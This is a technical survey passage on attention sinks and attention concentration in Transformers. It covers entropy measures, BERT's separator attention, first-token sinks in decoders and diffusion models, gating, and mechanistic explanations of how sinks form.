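The entropy of a row with weights p₁ to pₙ measures how widely the row spreads its attention:

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + pₙ ln pₙ)

The entropy H of an attention row, measured in nats, is 0 when one token has all the weight and ln n when all n tokens have the same weight. Raising e to the power of H gives an effective number of tokens, so a row with an entropy of 1.39 nats is as broad as an even split over four tokens. A simpler measure of concentration is the largest weight in the row.

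Researchers can check whether different queries attend most to the same token by computing the share of rows whose largest weight falls in the same column. They can also average a token's column to get the mean attention it receives. Most methods for detecting attention sinks start from this average.

The next table contains three invented maps for a text of four tokens. Each set of numbers is one row of a map.

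| Query | Diagonal map | Vertical stripe | Uniform map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) | (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) |
| Token 2 | (0.01, 0.97, 0.01, 0.01) | (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) |
| Token 3 | (0.01, 0.01, 0.97, 0.01) | (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) |
| Token 4 | (0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.97) | (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) |

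| Measure | Diagonal map | Vertical stripe | Uniform map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of each row, in nats | 0.17 | 0.17 | 1.39 |
| Largest weight in each row | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.25 |
| Share of queries with the same top token | 25% | 100% | no top token |
| Average attention received by token 1 | 0.25 | 0.97 | 0.25 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence between two rows, in bits | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |

The diagonal map is concentrated because every token attends only to itself, but it is not homogeneous because each row peaks at a different token. The vertical stripe is both concentrated and homogeneous, since every token attends to the same one. In the uniform map, all rows are identical but no token dominates. A single measure can mislead because it may not distinguish two of these maps. Entropy is the same for the diagonal map and the stripe, the average attention received by token 1 is the same for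 the diagonal and uniform maps, and the divergence between rows is zero for both the stripe and the uniform map.

Decoder attention needs extra care to interpret because some of the weight on the first token comes from the causal mask alone. If each token in a four-token sequence attends evenly to itself and the tokens before it, the first token receives weights of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, an average of 0.52. With 64 tokens the average is 0.07, more than four times what the first token would receive from uniform attention in an encoder.

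### How large does a stripe have to be?

Researchers have no common name for homogeneous maps. Some describe them as columns, others as vertical bars, balustrades or attention sinks. Published definitions of a sink also differ.

The most widely comparable figures come from Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*. For each head, they average the weights that all T tokens of a text give to the first token:

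α₁ = (A₁,₁ + A₂,₁ + … + A_T,₁) / T

The sink rate is the percentage of heads, over all layers, in which α₁ exceeds 0.3. Gu and colleagues acknowledge there is no principled way to choose the threshold. They found that the rate tends to fall as texts get longer, so they fixed the length at 64 tokens. With nine tokens or fewer, even uniform attention would exceed the threshold.

*A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition. A position is an ε-sink for a set of queries if every query in the set gives it a weight of at least 1 − ε. In the striped map above, token 1 is a 0.03-sink for all four queries. The paper also reports a continuous sink strength, which is the average weight the queries give the position.

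The survey by Su and colleagues gives another criterion, under which a token is a sink if the total attention it receives is more than τ times the average total, with 1,000 as an example of τ. Each row of attention weights sums to 1, so the average total is 1 and no token's total can exceed the number of rows. Taken literally, a threshold of 1,000 therefore rules out sinks in any text of 1,000 tokens or fewer. Su and colleagues add that a sink must also carry little information.

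### Translation encoders

Translation encoders have very peaked attention, but their attention maps usually don't have a single stripe across the whole map. Mareček and Rosa (2019), in *From Balustrades to Pierre Vinken*, plotted the encoder self-attention of models translating between English, French and German. They used ten sentences for each of the six translation directions, with 96 maps per sentence (6 layers of 16 heads). In most heads, nearly all the weight in each row fell on one position.

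Diagonal maps were common in the first layer, where tokens attended to themselves or to a neighbour. The most frequent pattern, found in about two thirds of the heads, was a row of short vertical bars along the diagonal, which Mareček and Rosa call a balustrade. In each bar, several consecutive tokens attend to the same position, so the map is homogeneous within a phrase but not across the sentence. For instance, if the first three of six tokens attend to token 3 and the last three to token 6, only 50% of queries share the same top token. Longer bars often fell on a punctuation mark or a conjunction, and some heads attended almost exclusively to the final punctuation.

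Attention was generally peaked, but some heads were exceptions. One or two heads typically spread their attention about evenly over every occurrence of the same subword, such as each "of" in the sentence. Mareček and Rosa could not identify a pattern in about a fifth of the heads.

They judged all this by eye, on a small sample. To check whether the bars related to syntax, they built phrase-structure trees from them for 1,000 sentences and compared the results with a standard parser's. The trees scored 6 to 13 F1 points above the best simple baseline, but their F1 was never much above 44%. So the bars are not placed at random, but they match conventional phrases only loosely.

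*Adaptively Sparse Transformers* (Correia, Niculae and Martins, 2019) reports figures for individual heads in an ordinary softmax model for English–German translation. Three self-attention heads gave the previous token a median weight of 93.5%, and one gave the next token about 95%. Another head gave the question mark 98.5% of the weight when the current token was a question word.

Attention this concentrated can still be informative. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (Voita, Talbot and colleagues, 2019) found that the most important and most "confident" heads in translation encoders had consistent roles, many of which made linguistic sense.

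### BERT, from the first layer to the last

In BERT, much of the attention goes to a few special tokens. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, measured the attention of all 144 heads of BERT-base on 1,000 Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens. In layers 6 to 10, the two separator tokens in each passage received more than half of the attention. Evenly spread attention would have given them about 1/64.

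Heads in early layers often attend to the classification token, heads in middle layers to the separators, and heads in the last layers to full stops and commas. Heads also attend to neighbouring tokens, mostly in the earlier layers. On average, four heads put more than half of their attention on the previous token, and five put more than half on the next token.

Some BERT heads, however, especially in the lower layers, had such high entropy that they typically gave no single word more than 10% of the weight. Their output was close to a plain average of the passage.

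Averages per head can also hide patterns that involve only a few tokens. In one head of layer 8, the direct object of a verb attends to that verb, and the most attended word was the correct verb in 86.8% of cases. Tokens other than nouns mostly attend to the separator in the same head, so the average attention on the separator doesn't reveal this pattern.

BERT does not always focus on special tokens. *An Exploratory Study on Code Attention in BERT* (2022) found very low attention on both the classification token and the separator when the input was program code, although the separator received more than the classification token in every layer. Low entropy can also have other causes. *Opening the Black Box* (Ballout et al., 2023) measured entropy in a 12-layer pretrained language model on a non-language task and found the lowest values mostly in layers 6 to 11. In layer 6, where entropy was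 lowest, the tokens of each sub-sequence attended to the operator that applied to them, which produced several stripes in one attention map, each on an informative token.

*Self-attention vector output similarities reveal how machines pay attention* (Halevi, Tzach and colleagues, 2025) describes BERT's attention as dispersed in the first layers and focused along the diagonal in the middle ones. In the last layers, nearly all heads had column-like maps, in which the rows are alike, with the columns on full stops and commas.

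The end of this sequence agrees with Clark and colleagues' results, but the middle does not fit them well, because they found most of the attention there on separators. Clark and colleagues' averages over 1,000 passages are better evidence than the example maps behind this part of Halevi and colleagues' description.

When Halevi and colleagues added up one head's attention maps over many texts, the vertical columns disappeared and a diagonal remained. Full stops occur at different positions in different texts, so the columns blur, whereas a weak tendency for tokens to attend to themselves or a neighbour shows up in the same place every time. An average map can therefore look diagonal even if every map in it has vertical columns.

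Yuan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models*, compared the rows of each attention map by treating them as vectors and projecting them onto a plane with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variation. The rows were scattered in BERT's early layers, closer together in the later layers, and in one tight cluster in the last layer.

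This is evidence of similar rows, but only for the first head of each layer, and a uniform map would produce the same cluster as a stripe. The columns that Halevi and colleagues saw make a stripe the more likely reading. Yuan and colleagues use "token homogeneity" to mean that the vectors of different tokens become similar, which is a different property. They found this in the final layers of BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA and inferred that attention is similar too. That inference is weak because a token's vector also depends on the residual connection and the feed-forward blocks.

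At least one row of attention weights in BERT's last layer, the one for the classification token, is spread over many tokens. Clark and colleagues measured its average entropy at 3.89 nats, equivalent to an even split over about 49 tokens. People most often use this row to explain a BERT classifier, so the concentration of other rows is a poor guide to the attention used in those explanations.

Image encoders also concentrate attention on single tokens, known as sinks. Fesser and colleagues examined two sizes of DINOv2 and one OpenCLIP model, all vision Transformers that divide an image into patches. The classification token attracted the most attention in early layers, but individual patches did in deeper layers. Only certain heads had sinks. In the large DINOv2 model, some heads had one for nearly 80% of images, while heads next to them never did.

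### The first token in decoders

In large language models, attention usually concentrates on the first token, whatever that token is. The table shows the sink rates Gu and colleagues measured, as percentages of heads. The chat versions are the same models after further training to follow instructions.

| Model | Ordinary text | Random tokens | One token repeated | Chat version, ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
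| GPT2-XL | 77.0 | 70.3 | 62.3 | – |
| Mistral-7B | 97.5 | 75.2 | 0 | 88.3 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 92.5 | 90.1 | 0 | 92.9 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 99.0 | 91.2 | 0 | 98.9 |

A rate of 99% means that the first token receives an average weight above 0.3 in 99% of heads. Uniform attention would have given it only 0.07 in these texts, so nearly every head gives the first token far more than a uniform share. The subject of the text made almost no difference to the rate, and using random tokens lowered it only moderately.

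Repeating one token removed the sink in three of the four models. In those three, position encodings affect only the comparison between queries and keys, so identical tokens, including the first, keep identical vectors. GPT2-XL, the fourth, adds a learned position vector to each token, so its first token still differs from the rest.

Small decoders have sinks too, including one with only 14 million parameters, but the rates vary. A LLaMA-style model that Gu and colleagues trained, with about 60 million parameters, reached a sink rate of 18%.

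These rates cover whole models, and figures for single layers are harder to find. Su and colleagues report in their survey that the first two layers of LLaMA2-7B attend mostly to recent tokens, while all heads in the later layers concentrate on the first token. The model has 32 layers, so if every head outside the first two layers had a sink, the rate would be 93.75%, close to the 92.5% in the table. They also report that the first token has the largest weight in 98% of heads in LLaMA and other common models. Full stops, line breaks and words with little meaning can also become sinks.

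### Secondary sinks

Later work found that some sinks exist only in part of the network. Wong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks*, call a sink primary if it emerges in the same early layer as the first token's sink and lasts through the rest of the network. A secondary sink attracts less attention than a primary one, typically emerges in a middle layer, and may later fade.

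One study ran long mathematical solutions through 11 families of decoders. In DeepSeek-14B, the first three tokens were primary sinks. Tokens at positions 1,120, 2,768 and 9,530 behaved like ordinary tokens up to layer 22, then became secondary sinks. Secondary sinks lasted between 2 and 22 layers. They can form anywhere in a text, typically on tokens with little meaning.

Wong and colleagues noticed that sinks in some models had vectors pointing in nearly the same direction as the first token's. To find these sinks, they looked for tokens whose vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the first token's, rather than searching every model's attention maps. They then scored each sink by the average attention it receives from its own position and all later ones, averaged over the heads of a layer.

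The first token's score was lowest in the middle layers, around the depth at which secondary sinks appeared. Wong and colleagues suggest that secondary sinks may compensate for this dip. The matching depths are consistent with that, but the study did not test what happens to the first token's score when the secondary sinks are absent. The dip also means that the first-token stripe did not simply strengthen with depth.

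Secondary sinks appeared in several families of Qwen models but not in some other models, such as CodeLlama, and small base models had few or none. They became more prominent after further training on large amounts of mathematics. In larger models they tended to fall into a few groups (three in QwQ-32B and six in Qwen3-14B), and the sinks in each group shared a starting layer and lifetime. Sink rates measured on the first token of a 64-token text do not count secondary sinks.

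### Sinks without a causal mask

Diffusion language models are a useful comparison because they generate text without a causal mask. They start from a sequence of mask tokens and replace some with words at each step. Every position can attend to the whole sequence throughout, including positions that have no word yet.

In *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models*, Rulli, Petruzzi and colleagues (2025) examined three such models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They counted a token as a sink if the average attention it received exceeded that of the other tokens by a threshold. The paper gives the threshold as 3, which can't be on the same scale as an average that never exceeds 1. But they chose the threshold to exclude at least 96% of tokens, so the sinks are clear outliers.

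All three models had sinks, but not always at the start of the text, and many moved during generation. In LLaDA-8B, a sink often stayed in place for several steps and then vanished, though one lasted only a single step. The sinks tended to be punctuation, white space and end-of-text tokens, and deeper layers had only one or two each. Some heads in the deepest layers had two sinks at once, one for queries that were still masked and another for queries that already had a word.

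In Dream-7B, which started from the weights of an ordinary decoder, sinks often began at the rightmost masked token and moved left as the model filled in the text. Sinks in MMaDA-8B mostly stayed in place, and most of its layers had no clear sinks.

Rulli and colleagues then blocked attention to the strongest sinks and tested the models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The table shows the share of correct answers. Llama-3.1-8B is an ordinary decoder.

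| Model | No sinks blocked | 1 blocked | 5 blocked | 10 blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dream-7B | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| LLaDA-8B | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| MMaDA-8B | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.85 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

Blocking one attention sink made the decoder, Llama-3.1-8B, fail, while the diffusion models still performed well with five blocked. On a programming test, blocking one sink reduced Llama-3.1-8B's score from 0.66 to 0, but the score of Dream-7B, a diffusion model, rose from 0.60 to 0.64.

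The contrast is large, but Rulli and colleagues did not choose the sinks in quite the same way for both kinds of model. For the diffusion models, they used the attention maps of the previous step, so a sink that had just moved could go unblocked. For the decoder, they used only the last token's row. They suggest that diffusion models are robust because each step fills in only the words predicted with the most confidence, and a position that depended on the blocked sink can be left for later.

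This comparison shows that stripes do not require a causal mask, as BERT's separators had already suggested. The mask seems to help fix the stripe to the first token, but the two kinds of model also differ in training objective and in how they generate text.

### Cross-attention

Far fewer studies have measured concentration in cross-attention. Correia and colleagues made the most direct comparison with self-attention. They replaced softmax with α-entmax, a function that can give a token a weight of exactly zero. When the parameter α is 1, the function is identical to softmax, and larger values give more tokens zero weight.

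In the example "the cat sleeps", the scaled scores in the row for "sleeps" were 0, 2 and 1, and softmax turned them into weights of 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24. With α = 1.5 the weights would be 0, 0.83 and 0.17. With α = 2, "cat" would receive all the weight.

Correia and colleagues trained translation models with six encoder and six decoder layers, letting each head learn its own α between 1 (softmax) and 2. For English–German translation, they measured density, the share of tokens with a weight above zero. Encoder self-attention heads split into two groups, one with α close to 2 and the other with α much closer to 1. In decoder self-attention and cross-attention, α formed a single group. Many encoder heads were extremely sparse, whereas density varied more evenly across heads in decoder self-attention and cross-attention.

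The three types of attention hardly differed when all heads had the same fixed α of 1.5, so the contrast appeared only when each head could learn its own α. Correia and colleagues suspect that decoder self-attention stays denser because it has fewer tokens to attend to and would lose too much by ignoring many of them. This can't explain cross-attention, which has access to the whole source sentence.

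Heads in the last layers were also denser on average than those in the first. In BERT, by contrast, the broadest heads are in the lower layers.

However, a denser row can also be more concentrated. A row with weights of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 is fully dense, but it is more concentrated than one with weights of 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0. All softmax rows have a density of 1, so these results can't be compared with the figures for BERT or LLaMA. The models with sparse attention translated at least as well as those with softmax, so the sparsity is not a sign of poor training.

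Two studies of summarisation compared encoder self-attention with cross-attention in an ordinary softmax Transformer whose encoder and decoder each had four layers of eight heads. The first, *Do Transformer Attention Heads Provide Transparency in Abstractive Summarization?* (Baan, ter Hoeve and colleagues, 2019), recorded how often a head's largest weight fell on a token next to the current one. For cross-attention, this means a token next to the generated word where that word occurs in the article. At least nine encoder heads and four cross-attention heads focused on these neighbouring tokens.

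The second study, *Understanding Multi-Head Attention in Abstractive Summarization* (Baan, ter Hoeve and colleagues, 2019), added stricter thresholds, using 1,000 news articles. Six heads placed their largest weight on the preceding or following token at least 80% of the time. At least five cross-attention heads placed theirs on the preceding, current or following token at least 70% of the time. These figures show where the largest weight falls, not how large it is. In a 400-word article, a weight of 0.05 could easily be the largest in its row.

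Other results in the same study suggest that cross-attention is fairly spread out even in specialised heads. Names of people, places and organisations made up about 10% of the tokens in an article, and the cross-attention head that focused on them most placed about 30% of its attention on them. Retraining the model with a different random seed produced a similar number of heads that attended to relative positions, but none that focused on place names.

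### Which results can be compared

Of the studies covered here, only Correia and colleagues measured all three types of attention in the same model with the same metric, and that model did not use softmax. Baan and colleagues used the same metrics for encoder self-attention and cross-attention. They left out decoder self-attention, partly because the number of tokens it can attend to grows at every step, which makes averages harder to interpret.

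The average attention that a token receives is the closest thing to a common measure, since researchers have used it for decoders, vision encoders and diffusion models. But the studies used different thresholds, text lengths and models, so the published figures cannot establish whether attention is generally more concentrated in encoders or in decoders. None of these studies reports a sink rate for cross-attention, the least studied of the three types.

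| Module | Model | Measure | Finding | Study | Year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder self-attention | Translation models | Inspection of maps | Nearly all weight on one token in most rows; short bars in about 2/3 of heads | Mareček and Rosa | 2019 |
| Encoder self-attention | BERT-base | Share of attention per type of token | More than half on separators in layers 6–10 | Clark and colleagues | 2019 |
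| Encoder self-attention | BERT | Inspection of maps | Columns on full stops and commas in nearly all heads of the last layers | Halevi and colleagues | 2025 |
| Encoder self-attention | BERT-base, first head of each layer | Projection of rows onto a plane | Rows cluster tightly in the last layer | Yuan and colleagues | 2025 |
| Encoder self-attention | DINOv2 and OpenCLIP | Token with the most attention received | Classification token in early layers, image patches in later ones | Fesser and colleagues | 2026 |
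| Decoder self-attention | GPT2-XL, Mistral, LLaMA2 and LLaMA3 | Sink rate of the first token | 77–99% of heads | Gu and colleagues | 2024 |
| Decoder self-attention | DeepSeek-14B | Average attention received, by layer | First-token sink weakest in middle layers, where secondary sinks emerge | Wong and colleagues | 2025 |
| Self-attention without a causal mask | LLaDA, Dream and MMaDA | Average attention received, by generation step | Sinks in all three, many of them moving | Rulli and colleagues | 2025 |
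| Encoder self-attention and cross-attention | Summarisation model | Position of the largest weight | Focus on relative positions in at least 9 of 32 encoder heads and 4 of 32 cross-attention heads | Baan and colleagues | 2019 |
| All three types | Translation model with α-entmax | Share of tokens with a weight above zero | Many extremely sparse heads in the encoder; density more evenly distributed in the other two | Correia and colleagues | 2019 |

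## Why do so many tokens attend to the same uninformative token?

The most common explanation of attention sinks is that the weights in each row must add up to one, so when no token has information relevant to a head, the head puts its weight on a token whose value vector is close to zero. This makes the head's output close to zero too. Researchers call this behaviour a no-op, after the programming term for an instruction that does nothing.

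### How a sink switches a head off

Suppose a row gives weight s to a sink whose value vector is exactly zero. The other weights then add up to 1 − s. If we divide each of them by 1 − s, they add up to one again, and the head's output becomes

output = (1 − s) × (average of the other tokens' values, using the rescaled weights)

In *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) call the factor 1 − s an implicit gate. It scales the whole output but leaves the proportions between the other tokens unchanged.

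We can add a start token with the value (0, 0) to the earlier example, "the cat sleeps". In the row for "sleeps", the scaled scores of the three words stay at 0, 2 and 1, while the start token's score varies.

| Score of the start token | Its weight, s | Weight on "cat" | Gate, 1 − s | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no start token | – | 0.67 | 1 | (0.33, 1.58) |
| 0 | 0.08 | 0.61 | 0.92 | (0.31, 1.45) |
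| 2.41 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 | (0.17, 0.79) |
| 5 | 0.93 | 0.05 | 0.07 | (0.02, 0.11) |

In every row of the table, "cat" has 67% of the weight that isn't on the start token. The gate is one half when the sink's score equals the logarithm of the sum of the other tokens' exponentials, here ln 11.11 = 2.41. In general,

1 − s = σ(ln(sum of the other exponentials) − score of the sink)

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. All the scores depend on the query, so the same head can be active at one position and idle at the next.

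The derivation assumes that the sink's value vector is zero, and in real sinks it is close to zero. Fu and colleagues found that the first token's value vector was far shorter than those of later tokens in several ordinary decoders. Setting it to exactly zero barely reduced performance. In OpenAI's gpt-oss models, the learned extra term in the softmax denominator has no value vector, so the formula holds exactly.

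Gu and colleagues also found that the first token has short keys and value vectors. A short key normally produces a small score, but the first token still gets the highest score because its key points in nearly the same direction as the later tokens' queries.

### An early test on BERT

Clark and colleagues proposed an early version of the no-op account in 2019 to explain why BERT's separators receive so much attention. Their results counted against another explanation they had considered, that separators collect information about a whole passage for other heads to read. Separators would have to attend broadly to the passage to do this, but they gave more than 90% of their attention to themselves and each other. Some context could still build up in them over many layers, and Pascual and colleagues later found general context in BERT's separators.

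Clark and colleagues then computed the gradient of BERT's training loss with respect to each attention weight. Separators began to receive large weights in layer 5, and from that layer on the gradients for those weights were very small. They concluded that changing how much attention a separator receives hardly affects BERT's output.

This conclusion is a little too strong. The gradient for one weight treats all the other weights as fixed, so it is zero if the token's value vector is zero. But in the running model, any weight taken from the separator must go to other tokens. In the table above, lowering the start token's weight from 0.93 to 0.08 makes the output vector 13 times as long. The gradient test is good evidence that separators contribute little themselves, but not that the amount of weight they receive is unimportant.

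*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo et al., 2025) describes a head in the decoder Gemma 7B that switches on and off in this way. If the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends sharply to it. Otherwise, it attends to the start token. Of the value vectors the paper plots for this head, the start token's is the shortest and the apostrophe's is the longest.

### A task that softmax cannot solve without a sink

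*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that for one kind of task, sinks are unavoidable whatever the training method. The task resembles what the apostrophe head does. Each sequence has a start token, one trigger token at a random later position, and ordinary tokens with random content. At the trigger, the model must output the average of all tokens after the start token, up to and including the trigger. At every other position, it must output zero.

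A sequence with the start token, one ordinary token a and then the trigger shows why this requires a sink. At a, the head can divide its weight only between the start token and a itself. If a gets a weight of 0.5, the value matrix has to turn a into roughly zero, because the output there must be zero for every possible a. But then the head can't retrieve a for the average at the trigger. The head must therefore keep a's value intact and, at a, put nearly all the weight on the start token.

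For any positive ε and δ, the theorem guarantees that if a model with one attention layer has a small enough worst-case error, the start token receives a weight of at least 1 − ε at every position except the trigger, with probability at least 1 − δ. The result for models with several layers is much weaker. It guarantees a sink at one or more positions in at least one layer, but doesn't determine which layer or positions.

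The proof relies on two properties of softmax: its weights sum to at least some positive constant, and adding a token never increases another token's weight. ReLU attention, which sets negative scores to zero and doesn't normalise the rest, has no minimum sum. Ran-Milo constructs a one-layer model with ReLU attention that solves the task exactly and gives the start token no weight outside the trigger position. In experiments with 16-token sequences, trained softmax models developed strong sinks and ReLU models did not. One head in a four-layer softmax model with four heads per layer also had no sink, which the weaker theorem allows.

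The theorem covers attention layers without feed-forward blocks on an artificial task. It shows that softmax alone can force a sink, but not that every sink in a language model exists for this reason. Ran-Milo expects that penalising attention to the start token may only move the sink elsewhere, and recommends giving heads another way to output zero.

### Giving heads an explicit gate

In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested such an alternative. They multiplied each head's output by a gate between 0 and 1, which the model computes from the vector at the query's position. A head can then reduce its output to almost nothing, whichever tokens it attends to. They compared variants in 15-billion-parameter models trained on 400 billion tokens.

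In the table, perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. MMLU is a test of general knowledge. The column of largest components shows the largest number in the vectors passed between layers, averaged over the layers.

| Variant | Average weight on the first token | Largest component | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.026 | 58.8 |
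| A gate for every component of a head's output | 4.8% | 94 | 5.761 | 60.8 |
| One gate per head | 7.3% | 98 | 5.792 | 60.1 |
| Gates shared by all heads | 30.1% | 286 | 5.801 | 60.1 |
| Gates on the value vectors instead | 29.7% | 125 | 5.820 | 59.2 |
| Gates that ignore the input | 36.4% | 471 | 5.917 | 59.0 |
| Gates limited to between 0.5 and 1 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.900 | 60.1 |

The last variant is the most informative for the no-op account because its gate can't fall below 0.5, so it can't switch a head off. With this gate, the sink stayed almost as strong as without one. Gates on the value vectors depend on the attended token instead of the query, so they can't silence a head for one query while leaving it active for another. They removed only about a third of the weight on the first token. The sink nearly disappeared only when each head had its own gate that depended on the query and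 could close.

Removing the sink does not explain the whole improvement, because the gate limited to between 0.5 and 1 left the sink in place but still achieved nearly half of the reduction in perplexity. Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the benefit to the gate's non-linearity. Without it, a head multiplies by its value and output matrices in a row, which is equivalent to multiplying by a single matrix of limited rank. Extra parameters alone don't explain the improvement either. Adding the same number of parameters, 201 million, as extra query heads lowered perplexity only to 5.953.

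The sinks also seemed harmless at the text lengths the models had trained on. Qiu and colleagues trained two 1.7-billion-parameter models, one gated and one not, on texts of up to 32,000 tokens. At that length, the gated model scored 79.8 on RULER, a test of long-context abilities, and the ordinary one scored 79.5. When they stretched the position encoding to cover 128,000 tokens without further training, the gated model scored 58.8 at the full length and the ordinary one 31.7. The researchers suggest that the ordinary model's sinks adapt poorly to the changed encoding, but offer no rigorous explanation.

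### How the first token comes to stand out

The no-op account explains why a sink is useful, but not how it forms. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, traced the mechanism in the smallest GPT-2 model (124 million parameters). Each GPT-2 head adds the same learned vector, the query bias, to every query. The score between a query and a key therefore includes the dot product of this bias with the key. This term is the same for every query, so it raises or lowers the key's whole column in the attention map.

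This shared part is unusually large for the first token. In GPT-2, the first layer's feed-forward block turns the learned position vector for position 1 into a signal with three extremely large components. The query bias and key matrix in later layers give those components particularly high weight, so the first token gets a high score from every query.

Ran-Milo and colleagues tested each part by changing it while GPT-2 processed 300 texts of 40 tokens each. They measured the average attention weight in layers 4 to 11 from tokens in the second half of each text to the first token.

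| Change | Weight on the first token |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Remove the query bias | 0.251 |
| Give the first token the position vector of the second | 0.017 |
| Swap the transformed position signals of the first two tokens | 0.035 |
| Make the same swap with the untransformed position vectors | 0.557 |
| Blank out the first word but keep its position vector | 0.561 |
| Skip all feed-forward blocks | 0.283 |
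| Disconnect the three large components from the keys | 0.367 |
| Disconnect three random components from the keys | 0.563 |

The first token's transformed position signal was decisive in drawing attention to it, while the word itself had almost no effect. Removing the query bias left 45% of the original attention weight, so other parts of GPT-2 must also contribute.

Ran-Milo and colleagues argue that sinks must form differently in different architectures, because other researchers have found them in models without a query bias, without feed-forward blocks and without position encodings. None of these three parts is therefore essential in general. Ran-Milo and colleagues infer this from published reports and did not examine those models. They also acknowledge that another model could produce a similar constant boost with other parameters.

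*Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) gives more direct evidence from LLaMA-2, which does not add position vectors to its tokens. After the model's first attention layer, the vectors of first tokens are cleanly separable from those of all later tokens. One neuron in a later feed-forward block responds to this difference and adds very large values to the first token's vector. When Yona and colleagues switched the neuron off, that vector became much shorter. They report similar mechanisms in LLaMA-1, LLaMA-3 and Mistral.

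LLaMA-2 can detect the first token because the causal mask lets that token attend only to itself, so its attention output contains nothing from other tokens. Averaging over a long run of identical tokens gives almost the same output, and Yona and colleagues found that the first layer can't reliably distinguish such a run from a first token. This fits Gu and colleagues' finding that repeating a single token removed the first-token sink in LLaMA and Mistral.

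Both mechanisms give the first token a few very large components. But when Qiu and colleagues added gates to the value vectors, the largest component fell from 1,053 to 125, while the first token still received an average attention weight of 30%. Extremely large components may therefore help form a sink but not be necessary for one.

### Causal masking and over-mixing

Because of the causal mask, the first token is the only token that every query in a decoder can attend to. If a model always begins its texts with the same start token, then at any given layer that token's vector is the same for every text. This makes it a convenient place for unused attention weight. But encoders and diffusion language models, which typically have no causal mask, have attention sinks too, so the mask can't be the whole explanation.

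Barbero and colleagues argue that having many idle heads helps a network because sinks slow over-mixing. With enough layers or a long enough text, context mixing can make the vectors of different tokens too similar to tell apart. The researchers derive an upper limit on how much a small change to token i can affect the final vector of token j. Like attention rollout, the limit multiplies the weights along each path from i to j and adds up the products. If a sink takes 90% of the weight at one step, only 10% is left for the other tokens, so less of the change can pass through.

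They illustrated this in Gemma 7B by changing one word in a prompt, such as "greatest" to "best", and measuring how far the change spread. Without the start token, the change spread much further and the attention maps became smoother.

This comparison is weakened by the possibility that removing the start token damages the model in other ways. Barbero and colleagues trained small models with a start token always in first place. Removing it reduced the share of heads with a sink from 91% to almost zero, but also raised the validation loss from 2.69 to 7.56. The wider spread in Gemma could partly reflect a similar breakdown. Models trained without a fixed start token still formed a sink at the first position, in 65% of heads under an ordinary causal mask.

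The over-mixing account also predicts more sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts. Barbero and colleagues trained models of about 120 million parameters on the same amount of text, divided into pieces of different lengths. They found essentially no sinks in models trained on 128-token pieces and many more in those trained on longer pieces, although the models reached similar losses. They also found that the share of heads in LLaMA 3.1 that gave the first token an average weight above 0.8 rose from 46% with 8 billion parameters to 73% with 70 billion and 78% with 405 billion.

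These trends fit the prediction, but they don't separate over-mixing from the simpler no-op account. Under the no-op account, an idle head also needs a stronger sink in a longer text, because more irrelevant tokens could draw weight away from it. The two accounts are compatible, since the no-op account describes what a sink does for a single head at a single position, and the over-mixing account describes the benefit when many heads use sinks over many layers. Qiu and colleagues' models show that a network can do well with hardly any attention to the first token, as long as it has another way to limit what its heads add.

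### Sinks that contribute something

Fesser and colleagues distinguish two kinds of sink that produce the same stripe in an attention map. Heads that attend to a no-op sink are idle, while a broadcast sink has a value vector of ordinary length and adds nearly the same vector to every token that attends to it.

To tell them apart, Fesser and colleagues look at the length of the sink's value vector. If a head gives the sink a weight of at least 1 − ε and its output is no longer than δ, then

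length of the sink's value ≤ (δ + ε × length of the longest value) / (1 − ε)

With ε = 0.03, δ = 0.01 and no value vector longer than 1, the sink's value vector can have a length of at most 0.04. So if an idle head has a strong sink, that sink's value vector must be short. For broadcast sinks, they also check whether the head's outputs at different positions all point along nearly the same line.

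In a large DINOv2 vision model, the sinks fell into two groups, no-op and broadcast. The no-op sinks, in early and middle layers, mostly had value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length. The broadcast sinks, in deeper layers, had value vectors of ordinary length and added nearly the same vector at every position. Fesser and colleagues then tested how changing the sinks affected the model's final vectors. Setting a no-op sink's value to zero made little difference, but blocking attention to it was much more disruptive because its attention weight then went to other tokens. For broadcast sinks, both changes had a large effect.

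However, replacing a broadcast sink's value with the one from another image had much less effect than replacing it with an ordinary token's value. These sinks therefore add largely the same thing for every image. They seem to act more like a constant that the head adds when needed than like a summary of the image.

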